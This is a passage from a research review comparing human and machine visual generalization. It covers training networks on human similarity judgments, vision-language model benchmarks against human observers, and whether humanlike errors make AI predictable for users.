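Fitting a transform only to the human choices made the model agree with people much more often, but lowered its few-shot accuracy by 20 points. The transform disrupted the fine distinctions that the human choices contain little information about. Only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour.

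The version in the last column, called gLocal, adds a second loss that penalizes changes in which pictures are close to one another:

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − wI‖²

L_global is the odd-one-out loss, L_local compares the similarities of ImageNet pictures before and after the transform, and α sets the balance between them. The last term keeps W close to wI, a matrix that only rescales the representation. With this loss, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was almost as high as before.

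The few-shot gains were largest where categories were broad. On Entity-13, which sorts ImageNet pictures into 13 broad categories, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the finest-grained tests, two of the four CLIP models did slightly worse. Networks trained on ImageNet improved on the broad categories but hardly at all on the rest, perhaps because their representations lacked some of the concepts that people use. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the transform to answers chosen to differ from the human ones. This either changed nothing or made few-shot learning considerably worse, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

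### Ten million simulated judgments

A linear transform can only rearrange what a network already represents. Retraining the network could change more, but it needs far more judgments than people can provide. *Words are all you need?* (2022) calculates that comparing every pair in a set of 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion judgments, and ImageNet has over a million images.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a study that *Nature* published in 2025, got around this by simulating the judgments. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

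1. Fit a linear transform to a large SigLIP model, the "teacher", so that it predicts human answers in THINGS, including how uncertain people are.
2. Use the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters.
3. Draw 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each pair.
4. Train other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities.

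For each set of three, the student's loss is

Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A further term penalizes the student's weights for moving far from their original values.

To find out what the human data contributed, the team repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to human answers. The percentages below show how often three students agreed with people on THINGS. Guessing would give 33.3%, and differences between people limit the score to about 66.7%.

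| Student | Before | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

There is strong evidence that training networks on human similarity judgments helps them predict such judgments, and that the improvement extends to other tests. For a new dataset called Levels, 473 people picked the odd one out of three ImageNet pictures. When the pictures came from three different categories, the student networks agreed with the majority 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 35% to 57% before the training. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The networks could score higher than that because always giving the most popular answer would score 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, scored 61%.

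The student models' uncertainty also became more humanlike after training. People take longer to choose from a set of three images when the choice is unclear. On these broad comparisons, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from less than 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a flexible mapping from one system to another can hide real differences between them. This concern applies to the teacher, whose matrix W has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers. A good fit shows that the model's representation contains the information needed to predict people's judgments, but not that it was organized like people's representations. The concern matters less for the students because their own representations changed.

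### Gains on new breeds, but little on noise

With only one labelled picture per category, AligNet training raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Most of this gain did not depend on the human data, since students did nearly as well with the teacher that had not been fitted to human judgments. The human data still gave a small advantage in 80 of 110 comparisons.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested robustness to distribution shift with BREEDS, a group of four benchmarks where the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same category. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles as dogs. AligNet training improved every type of model on all four benchmarks. This makes sense because pulling the representations of all dogs closer together should help a classifier extend "dog" to an unfamiliar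 breed.

Nothing in the odd-one-out task prepares a network for noise or blur in the same way. The average gains on other shifted images were 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks tend to get wrong, but only 1.8 on the corruptions of ImageNet-C and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP models became slightly worse on corruptions and renditions, and for the newer SigLIP 2 the effect on these robustness tests was negligible or negative. (One comparison in the paper seems to show accuracy on ImageNet-C doubling, from 34.3% to 72.3%, but the lower figure comes from another group's survey and not from the same model before training.)

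It is also unclear how much of the gain on shifted images comes from human judgments. The team reports the comparison with the other teacher for few-shot learning but not for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, and in few-shot learning the human data made only a small difference. The teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on its own simulated answers, and some students overtook it, which the team takes as a sign that the human part of the data matters. Choosing two pictures from one cluster and one from another could also have helped, because random sets of three worked much worse for few-shot learning.

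People's disagreements about labels are another source of training data. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 answers about 10,000 tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, about 51 per picture. If 40 of 50 people call a blurry picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, the training target becomes 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog instead of simply "cat". The loss for a picture is

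−Σ p_human(c) log p_model(c)

summed over the categories c. Compared with ordinary labels, this raised the average accuracy of eight CNN architectures from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a more distant set where, for example, a zebra counted as a horse. The gain was small but occurred for every architecture. As with BREEDS, the shift was mainly in the kinds of object shown.

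Training on judgments of finer visual similarity has had mixed effects. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram et al. (2024) found that models trained on such judgments did better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and marking out regions of an image. None of these tasks measures recognition of distorted objects. *Beginning with You* (2025) reports that an image-text model given further training on judgments of this kind predicted 91% of the human choices in a validation set, but the share of pictures for which it ranked the right caption first fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Training on the human judgments first and on captions afterwards avoided this loss. gLocal was designed to prevent a similar collapse, in which a model fits the human answers at the expense of everything else it has learned.

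### A U-shaped relation

The training experiments compare a model with itself. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, instead compared 491 existing models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They began with a theoretical prediction. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a chair?" If the learner's own similarities differ from the teacher's on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries

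C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/C. With no disagreement C is 1, and with 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so the learner needs almost twice as many answers. At 50% it is zero, because the answers are no better than coin flips. With 90% disagreement C is 0.53 again, because a learner can simply reverse what an unreliable but consistent teacher says. Few-shot performance should therefore be good at high and low alignment and worst in between.

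The data had roughly this shape. One-shot accuracy was higher for models far from the average alignment in either direction, and this distance explained about 20% of its variation. The five most aligned models, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average also differed on shifted images (accuracy in percent):

| Images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
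| Renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These apparently large differences come from only fifteen models. Across all 491 models, after correcting for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations for renditions and sketches were at most 0.22, so they account for less than 5% of the variation.

The theory may also not explain the U. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement, whereas the statistical test put it at the average of the 491 models. A network whose similarities were unrelated to people's would be at the bottom of the theoretical curve, not on its left arm. To benefit from low alignment, a network would need similarities that were systematically opposite to people's, which a vision model seems unlikely to learn. A simpler possibility is that particular families of models produce the left arm. For example, all the BEiT models had very low alignment and high few-shot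 accuracy.

The right arm has a similar problem, because first training on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can generalize well without judging similarity as humans do, but weak evidence that making a model more aligned would help it generalize.

### Whether the errors become more humanlike

Measuring error consistency (κ) on distorted images before and after training would directly test whether the training makes a model's errors more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not do this for AligNet, and neither gLocal nor the comparison of 491 models included it. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-A is not a substitute, because a model can correct some of the errors that people don't make and keep others.

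The closest evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the spread of human labels. These networks were much less confident when wrong, and their second choices matched people's about 5% better. A network that would otherwise have called a cat a truck might call it a dog. This is a step towards humanlike errors, but the comparison with people used the same kind of small, undistorted photographs as the training. It also measured which alternatives seem plausible rather than which pictures the network gets wrong.

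Training on similarity judgments may do little to change how networks handle distorted images. People pick the odd one out from clear photographs, with plenty of time, and mostly by what the objects are, whereas errors on a blurred picture depend more on which visual details survive. AligNet changed the student networks' later layers most. When the team used the early layers to predict how people compare small distorted patches, the scores changed by less than 2 points and did not always improve.

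A model can also resemble people in one way without resembling them in another. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually raise accuracy, made vision transformers agree less with people's ratings of distorted pictures. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) separately measured how well models matched the parts of a picture that people attend to, their broad similarity judgments and their fine ones. Matching people's broad judgments was strongly correlated with how interpretable a model was, but matching their attention was not. The attention result is tentative, because its correlation of 0.14 and p-value of 0.80 imply a sample of only about six models.

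Similarity judgments are also not necessary for more humanlike errors, since Wolff and colleagues raised κ just by blurring the test images. The AligNet models are public, so researchers could run them on the same 17 image sets, alongside students of the teacher that used no human data. Comparing the two groups at similar accuracy would show whether the human judgments made the errors more humanlike.

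## Vision-language models tested against human observers

A vision-language model (VLM) produces answers in words, so researchers can test it with almost any question they would ask a person, such as what is wrong with a picture or where a tangled rope ends. But its errors have more possible causes than an image classifier's. The model may have failed to detect the relevant detail in the picture, or it may have detected the detail but misinterpreted the question or produced the wrong word.

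### Turning replies into scores

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs a lettered list of sixteen categories and told them to reply with only a letter. Some replied "H", others "H. cat." or a whole sentence. The team recovered the answer where it could and counted the rest as errors. This made little difference for most models, but GPT-4V (2023) refused to answer for about 10% of the pictures.

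Other researchers leave out unusable replies, which can change a score considerably. If a model is right about 80 of 100 pictures, wrong about 10 and refuses the other 10, it scores 80% when refusals count as wrong and 89% when they are left out. *More Accurate, Less Human* leaves out unusable replies. Its program also takes the first category a reply mentions, so "this is not a bear but a dog" would count as "bear".

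Developers rarely disclose the training data of commercial VLMs, so researchers usually can't rule out that it includes the test images. The risk is higher for image sets that have been public for years, such as the silhouettes and cue-conflict hybrids from 2018.

### How far a prompt can shift shape bias

Gavrikov and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question changes which cue a model relies on in hybrids such as the cat with elephant skin. When they asked "Which option best describes the image?", the VLMs had a shape bias of 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 and 96% for people. They then asked specifically about shape or texture, and used a language model to search for prompts that would shift the score further. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often the model named one of the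 two cues.

The search used the same pictures as the test, so it shows only that such prompts exist. Still, this one model's range across prompts is about as wide as the range across all the models under the neutral prompt. A VLM's shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Instructions also affect people's shape bias, which fell to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told observers to ignore shape.

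Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the idea to seven kinds of conflict. They showed the pictures to more than 54,000 people online and to open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. One kind of picture combined the coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0%. Viewing conditions may explain some of this difference, because fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant picture.

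Targeted prompts worked better for some cues than for others. The four models tested gave the matching answer at least 98% of the time when the question was about the left half of a picture or a word printed across it. Even the best model did so only 67% of the time for questions about fine detail. Showing the models five worked examples hardly helped with any cue.

### Brief human viewing and long machine reasoning

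The standard 200 ms trial suits comparisons with networks that process an image in a single pass. But a VLM can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and can draw on the image representation again for each word, so a person who sees the image for only 200 ms is at a disadvantage. People had 2.5 seconds on LAION-C, which made the comparison with GPT-4o fairer.

This problem affects *More Accurate, Less Human*, which tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes. The human data came from ten people in the 2018 texture experiments, who had seen each picture for only 300 ms. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human average, though for most of them the margin of error includes the human score. Here are some of the results, with error consistency (κ):

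| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |

Unlike earlier networks, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were at least as consistent with people as people were with each other. However, 80 pictures are too few to rank the models reliably. Newer models were not always more humanlike, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. Despite the paper's title, more accurate models also tended to have a slightly higher κ (a rank correlation of 0.38).

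People can far outperform vision-language models when they can look for as long as they like. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) made 85 realistic pictures for tasks that nobody can do at a glance, such as following a rope through its crossings, counting separate fields in an aerial view, or finding the differences between two panels. Three people working at their own pace averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per picture. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8.2%, and Claude Fable 5 3.5%.

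Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 did much better, scoring 50.6%, when it could write and run its own image-analysis code, but it often failed to detect the code's errors. In one maze, for example, its program misidentified a shadowed hedge as a path.

These tasks show that a time limit can hide a human advantage, since someone who saw the rope for only 200 ms could hardly have followed it. They involve no image distortion or object naming, so they do not show that people would beat the same models on blurred photographs. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

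*MarrBench* (2026) tests some of those successors on classic computer-vision tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.2, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both averaged 60.2. The models were better at recognizing what was in a picture than at marking exactly where it was. On one retinal-image task, a specialized network scored 97.5 and the best general model scored 18.8. This result compares machines with each other, so it does not show how far the models are from people.

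### Naming the distortion instead of the object

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could identify the distortion itself. Its 13,500 images came from applying 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs. Each question had four options, such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3 (Moderate)", and an answer was correct only if both the type and the level were right.

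The human baseline came from three people with imaging experience, who judged 256 of the pictures. Their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, and 51.6% for GPT-5.4. The human figure excludes 23 pictures on which all three disagreed, and counting these as errors would lower it to 59.8%. Individually, the three people averaged 60.2%, which is a fairer comparison for a model that answers once. The best model was therefore about as accurate as one experienced person, while GPT-5.4 was less accurate.

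The difference was larger for some distortions. One of them, called "denoise", makes a picture look too smooth, as if software had removed noise from it. People identified it 83% of the time, while models averaged 26%, about the same as guessing. The human figure is based on only six pictures, five of which were identified correctly, so the true rate could easily be 50%. The reason for the models' errors is also unclear. A model might detect that a picture is too smooth but label it as mildly blurred because it does not connect the appearance with the word "denoise", which people with imaging experience would know.

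People found it harder to judge a distortion's level than to name its type, choosing the right level 69.9% of the time and the right type 83.6% of the time. The levels come from an existing scale that observers can't know in advance, and some are nearly meaningless. For example, the mildest Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 0.1, leaves a picture practically unchanged. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% at the mildest level and 72.9% at the strongest, so its low average is a poor measure of how well it recognizes obvious distortions.

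The answer options are a more serious problem. One wrong option has the right type but the wrong level, another has the right level but the wrong type, and the third has both wrong. The correct answer is therefore usually the only option that shares its type with one other option and its level with another. An observer who noticed this could answer most questions without looking at the picture. The scores suggest that neither people nor models fully exploited the pattern, but the 25% expected from random guessing is still not a safe baseline.

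Extra reasoning did not help here either. In four of five comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did worse, by 2 to 8 points. The reasoning versions also sometimes reached their output limit before answering. Goyal and colleagues excluded these cases, which may have made the reasoning versions look slightly better than they were.

A distortion that looks mild can harm a model more than one that looks severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models on general questions about distorted pictures. Mild "glass blur", which shifts pixels slightly, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. A dark picture can look bad and still keep most of its detail. The study had no human observers, so people might show the same pattern.

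*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) found something similar when Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed the contents of 170 diagrams. Moderate JPEG compression reduced the share of perfect transcriptions by 8.2 percentage points, stronger compression reduced it by 4.1, and blur hardly changed it. Chance may explain why moderate compression did more harm than stronger compression, but it is less likely to explain the difference between JPEG compression and blur.

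### Tests designed for patients

Neuropsychologists have long needed to tell patients who cannot see a shape properly from those who cannot name it. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 51 tests from clinics and laboratories. The tests ranged from comparing line lengths to naming objects. Many of the pictures were newly generated or came from clinical test booklets that are not available online, so the models were less likely to have trained on them.

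The comparison used published results from healthy adults where these existed, and otherwise new data from 60 people who took the tests online at their own pace. Clinicians call a score a deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini on 16. On straightforward object recognition, including outlines and silhouettes, the models matched or beat people.

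The number of deficits does not show how large they are. If healthy people average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a score of 93% already counts as a deficit. The tests also used different types of question for different visual abilities. Object tests mostly required naming, whereas many of the simpler tests required choosing which of several pictures matched a target. People saw those pictures side by side, while the models received them one after another with labels such as "Option 1". Some of the models' failures may therefore reflect difficulty comparing pictures rather than difficulty detecting a line or a shape.

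The tests with overlapping letters avoid this problem. The models named separate letters as well as people did, but their accuracy fell considerably when the same letters overlapped. The question stayed the same, so the cause is probably visual. The results for matching partly hidden shapes are more ambiguous, because all three models scored below chance. A model that keeps choosing the wrong option must be responding to some difference between the options, and may be using a different criterion for "most similar".

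### What a model represents and what it reports

With open models, researchers can test whether a wrong answer comes from how the model represents the picture or from how it uses that representation to answer. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from the model's internal representation, then compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers in words. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to several older models. For LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, the probe identified dog breeds with 91.9% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only 19.9% of the time. The representation therefore contained enough information to tell the breeds apart, and the failure came later. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers trained it on labelled pictures of those breeds but gave the model only a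 list of names.

Spatial relations such as "left of" and "above" gave the opposite result. Probes on the image representation scored about 50% (chance was 25%), while the larger LLaVA-1.5 model answered 74% of questions correctly in words. The model could not have answered so well if the part that processes images had lost the spatial information, although Chandhok and colleagues concluded that it had. The probe used an average over all parts of the picture, which removes much of the information about where things are, so a low score can result from the probe's design.

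In the same study, adding noise, blur or snow to the images lowered the score of the probe on BLIP-2's image representation by 2.8 points, while the accuracy of the model's worded answers stayed at 38%. This stability is not evidence of robustness, because most of the visual information was not reaching the answers even on clean images.

Probes also help to explain why some prompts failed in the 2026 steering experiments. Gavrikov and colleagues could read the left and right halves of a picture, or a printed word, from the models' representations with 96% to 99% accuracy, but accuracy never exceeded 72% for pictures that combined coarse and fine patterns. The representations barely contain the information needed to tell these patterns apart, so a prompt cannot make the language model output it.

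The team then trained a few extra inputs for the image-processing part of two models, leaving the weights unchanged. With these inputs, the models chose the fine detail 87% and 99% of the time, compared with 58% and 48% with the best prompts. So the models could extract that detail but normally did not pass it on in a usable form.

Outside researchers cannot run such tests on GPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies do not release the models' internal representations. Researchers can still test these models by changing only the question, or only the picture, as with the overlapping letters.

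## Whether predictable AI behavior requires humanlike generalization

The best models match or beat people on many distorted images, but they still get different images wrong. This could be a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a kind of image that nobody has tested it on. The concern can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. People decide when to rely on a system by predicting where it will succeed.
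2. They make these predictions by assuming that it generalizes as they would.
3. A system that generalizes differently will therefore fail where they do not expect it to.
4. So a system is safe to use on unfamiliar inputs only if it generalizes as people do.

There is at least some evidence for the first three steps. The conclusion also requires assuming that people have no other way to find out where a system fails.

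### Choosing where to use a model

A standard benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions:

Σ p(x) t(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. But Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that people choose which questions to give a model, based partly on what they have seen it do. The accuracy they experience is

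Σ h(x) t(x)

where h(x) is how often they choose to give it question x.

A more capable model can give its users more wrong answers. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If the user assumes the second can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The second model still gives more right answers in total, so it is the worse choice only if its errors do enough harm to outweigh the extra right answers.

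Vafa and colleagues studied how people extrapolate by asking them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showing them its answer to a different question and letting them revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. But a small language model trained on the judgments distinguished pairs that changed people's estimates from pairs that did not 81% of the time, so people do extrapolate systematically.

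Vafa and colleagues then used the small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched these expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when errors were so serious that a user would need to be 99% confident. They concluded that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in those models.

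The evidence for that ranking is weak. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. By this estimate, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and the best-scoring model about 61%. The more reliable result is that, for all eight models, people would on average have expected a right answer where the model gave a wrong one. The study used text questions, and each person saw only one answer before revising, so it supports the argument about images only by analogy. It also did not measure how humanlike any of the models were.

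### What people expect of a machine

Mueller (2020) argues in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that people tend to assume image classifiers work like human vision, which is why the classifiers' mistakes seem so strange. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* by asking people which of two labels a ResNet-50 had given to a photograph. People predicted the label about 97% of the time when the network was right, but only about 26% of the time when it had mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a kind that networks often misclassify with high confidence. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

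People mostly chose the true label. They may have assumed that the network would label the image as they did, or only that it was usually right. The second assumption is reasonable for a good classifier, but in this experiment the network was wrong in two thirds of the trials.

People made better predictions in other experiments with such photographs. In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), they accurately predicted which photographs machines would get wrong and what the wrong label would be. For example, a machine might label a straw beach umbrella a "broom". The difference may come from the task. People can judge that one photograph is more likely to be misclassified than another without knowing how often a network fails, but in the ResNet-50 experiment they had to bet against a label they could see was correct.

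How well people can anticipate machine labels for artificial images depends on how researchers made the images. People could anticipate the labels in the eight experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which included the "crossword puzzle" noise patterns. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed with the networks no more often than chance on newly made images resembling television static.

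Evidence from other behavior is also mixed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's decisions were closer to human decisions than to GPT-4o's. That supports the argument's second step, but a study of trivia questions does not. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people estimated how many of 12 questions they had answered correctly, and how many another person or an AI had. Before any feedback, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more right than they had, but another person only 0.8 more. Their estimates for the AI also depended less on how well they thought they had done. People may therefore expect a machine to choose as they would without expecting it to know what they know.

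People may apply human standards even after learning that a system works differently. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. They knew that it could only detect people and could not judge danger, but where those people stood relative to the tracks still influenced the ratings most. However, participants were rating the AI's past performance and did not predict what it would do next.

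### Whether different means unpredictable

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) support the third step in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. They argue that people generalize by forming abstract concepts, often with the help of causal knowledge, while deep learning finds statistical patterns, so its behavior on OOD data can differ greatly from what people expect. They also say such methods are not robust to OOD data, which is too sweeping for images because the best models now do well on many distortions.

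Ilievski and colleagues argue that for people and AI to work together, it is generally enough that the AI's outputs match human concepts, even if it generalizes by a different process. People must still be able to assess those outputs and see the reasons behind them. The process matters more when the two disagree, as when an AI and a doctor identify different types of tumour, because they must then work through the concepts and relations behind their answers together. However, researchers can compare outputs only on cases they have tested. Two systems that agree on all of those could still disagree on a new kind of image, so the process may matter even where no disagreement has appeared.

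A system can be predictable without being humanlike. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on them without hesitation, as *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out. A system can become predictable because it matches what people already expect or because they learn what it can do.

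In one experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose from one to five. It was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not significant. An un-humanlike pattern of errors therefore did not noticeably put people off. However, the average bids do not show whether people could predict which diagrams the tool would fail on, which is what the argument is about.

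### Learning where a system fails

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which people learned to work around their AI partner's strange failures in a battle game. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that, for example, it stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No person would fail this way, but participants who understood the rule could lure the enemies elsewhere. The researchers suggest that a simple, consistent AI may be a better partner than a more capable but less predictable one.

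Explanations can also help people predict errors. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found in *Won't you see my neighbor?* that people predicted a classifier's errors better when they also saw the images that its early layers represented as most similar. When Folke and colleagues showed people which parts of a photograph had influenced the network, correct predictions for photographs the network got wrong rose from about 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance. For photographs it got right, correct predictions fell slightly, from 97% to 95%.

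Experience with an AI doesn't always teach people to judge its abilities accurately. After 16 sets of questions with feedback, participants in Kelly and colleagues' study still misjudged which topics the AI was good at. Updates can also make what users have learned out of date, a problem that Bansal and colleagues (2019) address in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. With OOD images, people are further limited to learning from conditions they have already met. A driver who knows that a camera fails in low sun can't infer from that how it will cope with wildfire smoke.

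### Partners that make different mistakes

When a person and a machine both classify an image, it can help if they make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs from the usual sixteen categories. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five CNNs with varying amounts of extra training on noisy pictures classified the same 4,800 images.

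A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or a person and a network. It also estimated how strongly the confidence of the two was correlated. This correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. For two equally good classifiers, the strength of the combined evidence is

r = (a / σ) √(2 / (1 + ρ))

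where a is how strongly the right label stands out for each of them, σ is the amount of random variation, and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 1, the partner adds nothing. At 0.7, the combined evidence is 8% stronger than that of one classifier alone, and at 0.4 it is 20% stronger.

Averaged over the five networks, a person and a network together correctly classified 93.3% of the least noisy images and 74.8% of the noisiest. Such a pair could outperform a pair of people or a pair of networks, but only if the person and the network had similar accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, for example, did not always outperform two people. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and they note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human processing.

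In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a program combined the human and machine answers after learning from labelled examples how reliable each source was. A person weighing a machine's advice may do this less well. Ilievski and colleagues cite evidence that, in many domains, human–AI teams do worse than the better of the two working alone. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that their method could be used in medicine and the justice system, but they tested it only on noisy photographs of everyday objects.

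Confidence scores can also help users anticipate a classifier's errors, even when those errors aren't humanlike. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 90%. Users could then check its less confident answers themselves, or it could abstain. In the noisy-image data, ignoring the networks' confidence lowered the accuracy of the combined answers on the noisiest images from 74.8% to 70.1%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) treats calibrated confidence and differences between members' errors as the two key conditions for a team to outperform its members.

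But a program's confidence score may be misleading on unfamiliar images, where users need it most. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of AI in pathology, warns that a program can misclassify a tissue sample with high confidence and so give the pathologist no reason to look again. A program designed to abstain when its confidence is low would still answer in such a case.

The last objection is that a system with fully humanlike errors would be wrong wherever people are, which limits its accuracy and makes it useless for catching their mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* describes 823 skin images that every model in the study misclassified, when chance would have produced about three at most. The chance figure assumes that all images are equally hard, so the result mainly shows that some are much harder than others. Another observer with the same weaknesses would not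 help with those images.

### An obscured stop sign

Whether similar errors help or harm depends on what the person is doing. Suppose a driver and a driver-assistance camera pass the same 1,000 partly hidden stop signs, and each would miss 100 of them. If the driver watches the road and the camera sounds an alert for every sign it detects, the car runs only the signs that both miss. They would both miss about 10 signs if their errors were unrelated. If they shared 50 misses, their error consistency (κ) would be 0.44, about the level between two people in the 2021 experiments. If they missed exactly the same signs, the camera would not prevent any of the driver's errors.

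The driver might instead leave the signs to the camera and take over only when it seems likely to fail. If 80 of the camera's 100 misses happen in thick fog or snow, the driver can recognize the danger and slow down, which leaves 20 unexpected misses. But if the camera fails mostly on signs with a sticker over one corner, which people still recognize easily, the driver has no reason to take over, and most of the 100 misses will be unexpected. The system is safer here when the camera and driver make similar errors, because the driver can use their own difficulty in seeing as a warning.

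Even then, a driver who has handed over the task only needs the camera to succeed wherever they expect it to, which is a weaker requirement than generalizing as people do. It would do no harm if the camera could also read signs through fog that people can't see through. The camera could even have a weakness that people don't have, such as failing when the sun is low behind a sign, if the driver knew about it and could notice the conditions in time. Stickers on signs are harder to deal with, because a driver who isn't watching the signs gets no warning unless the camera's confidence drops.
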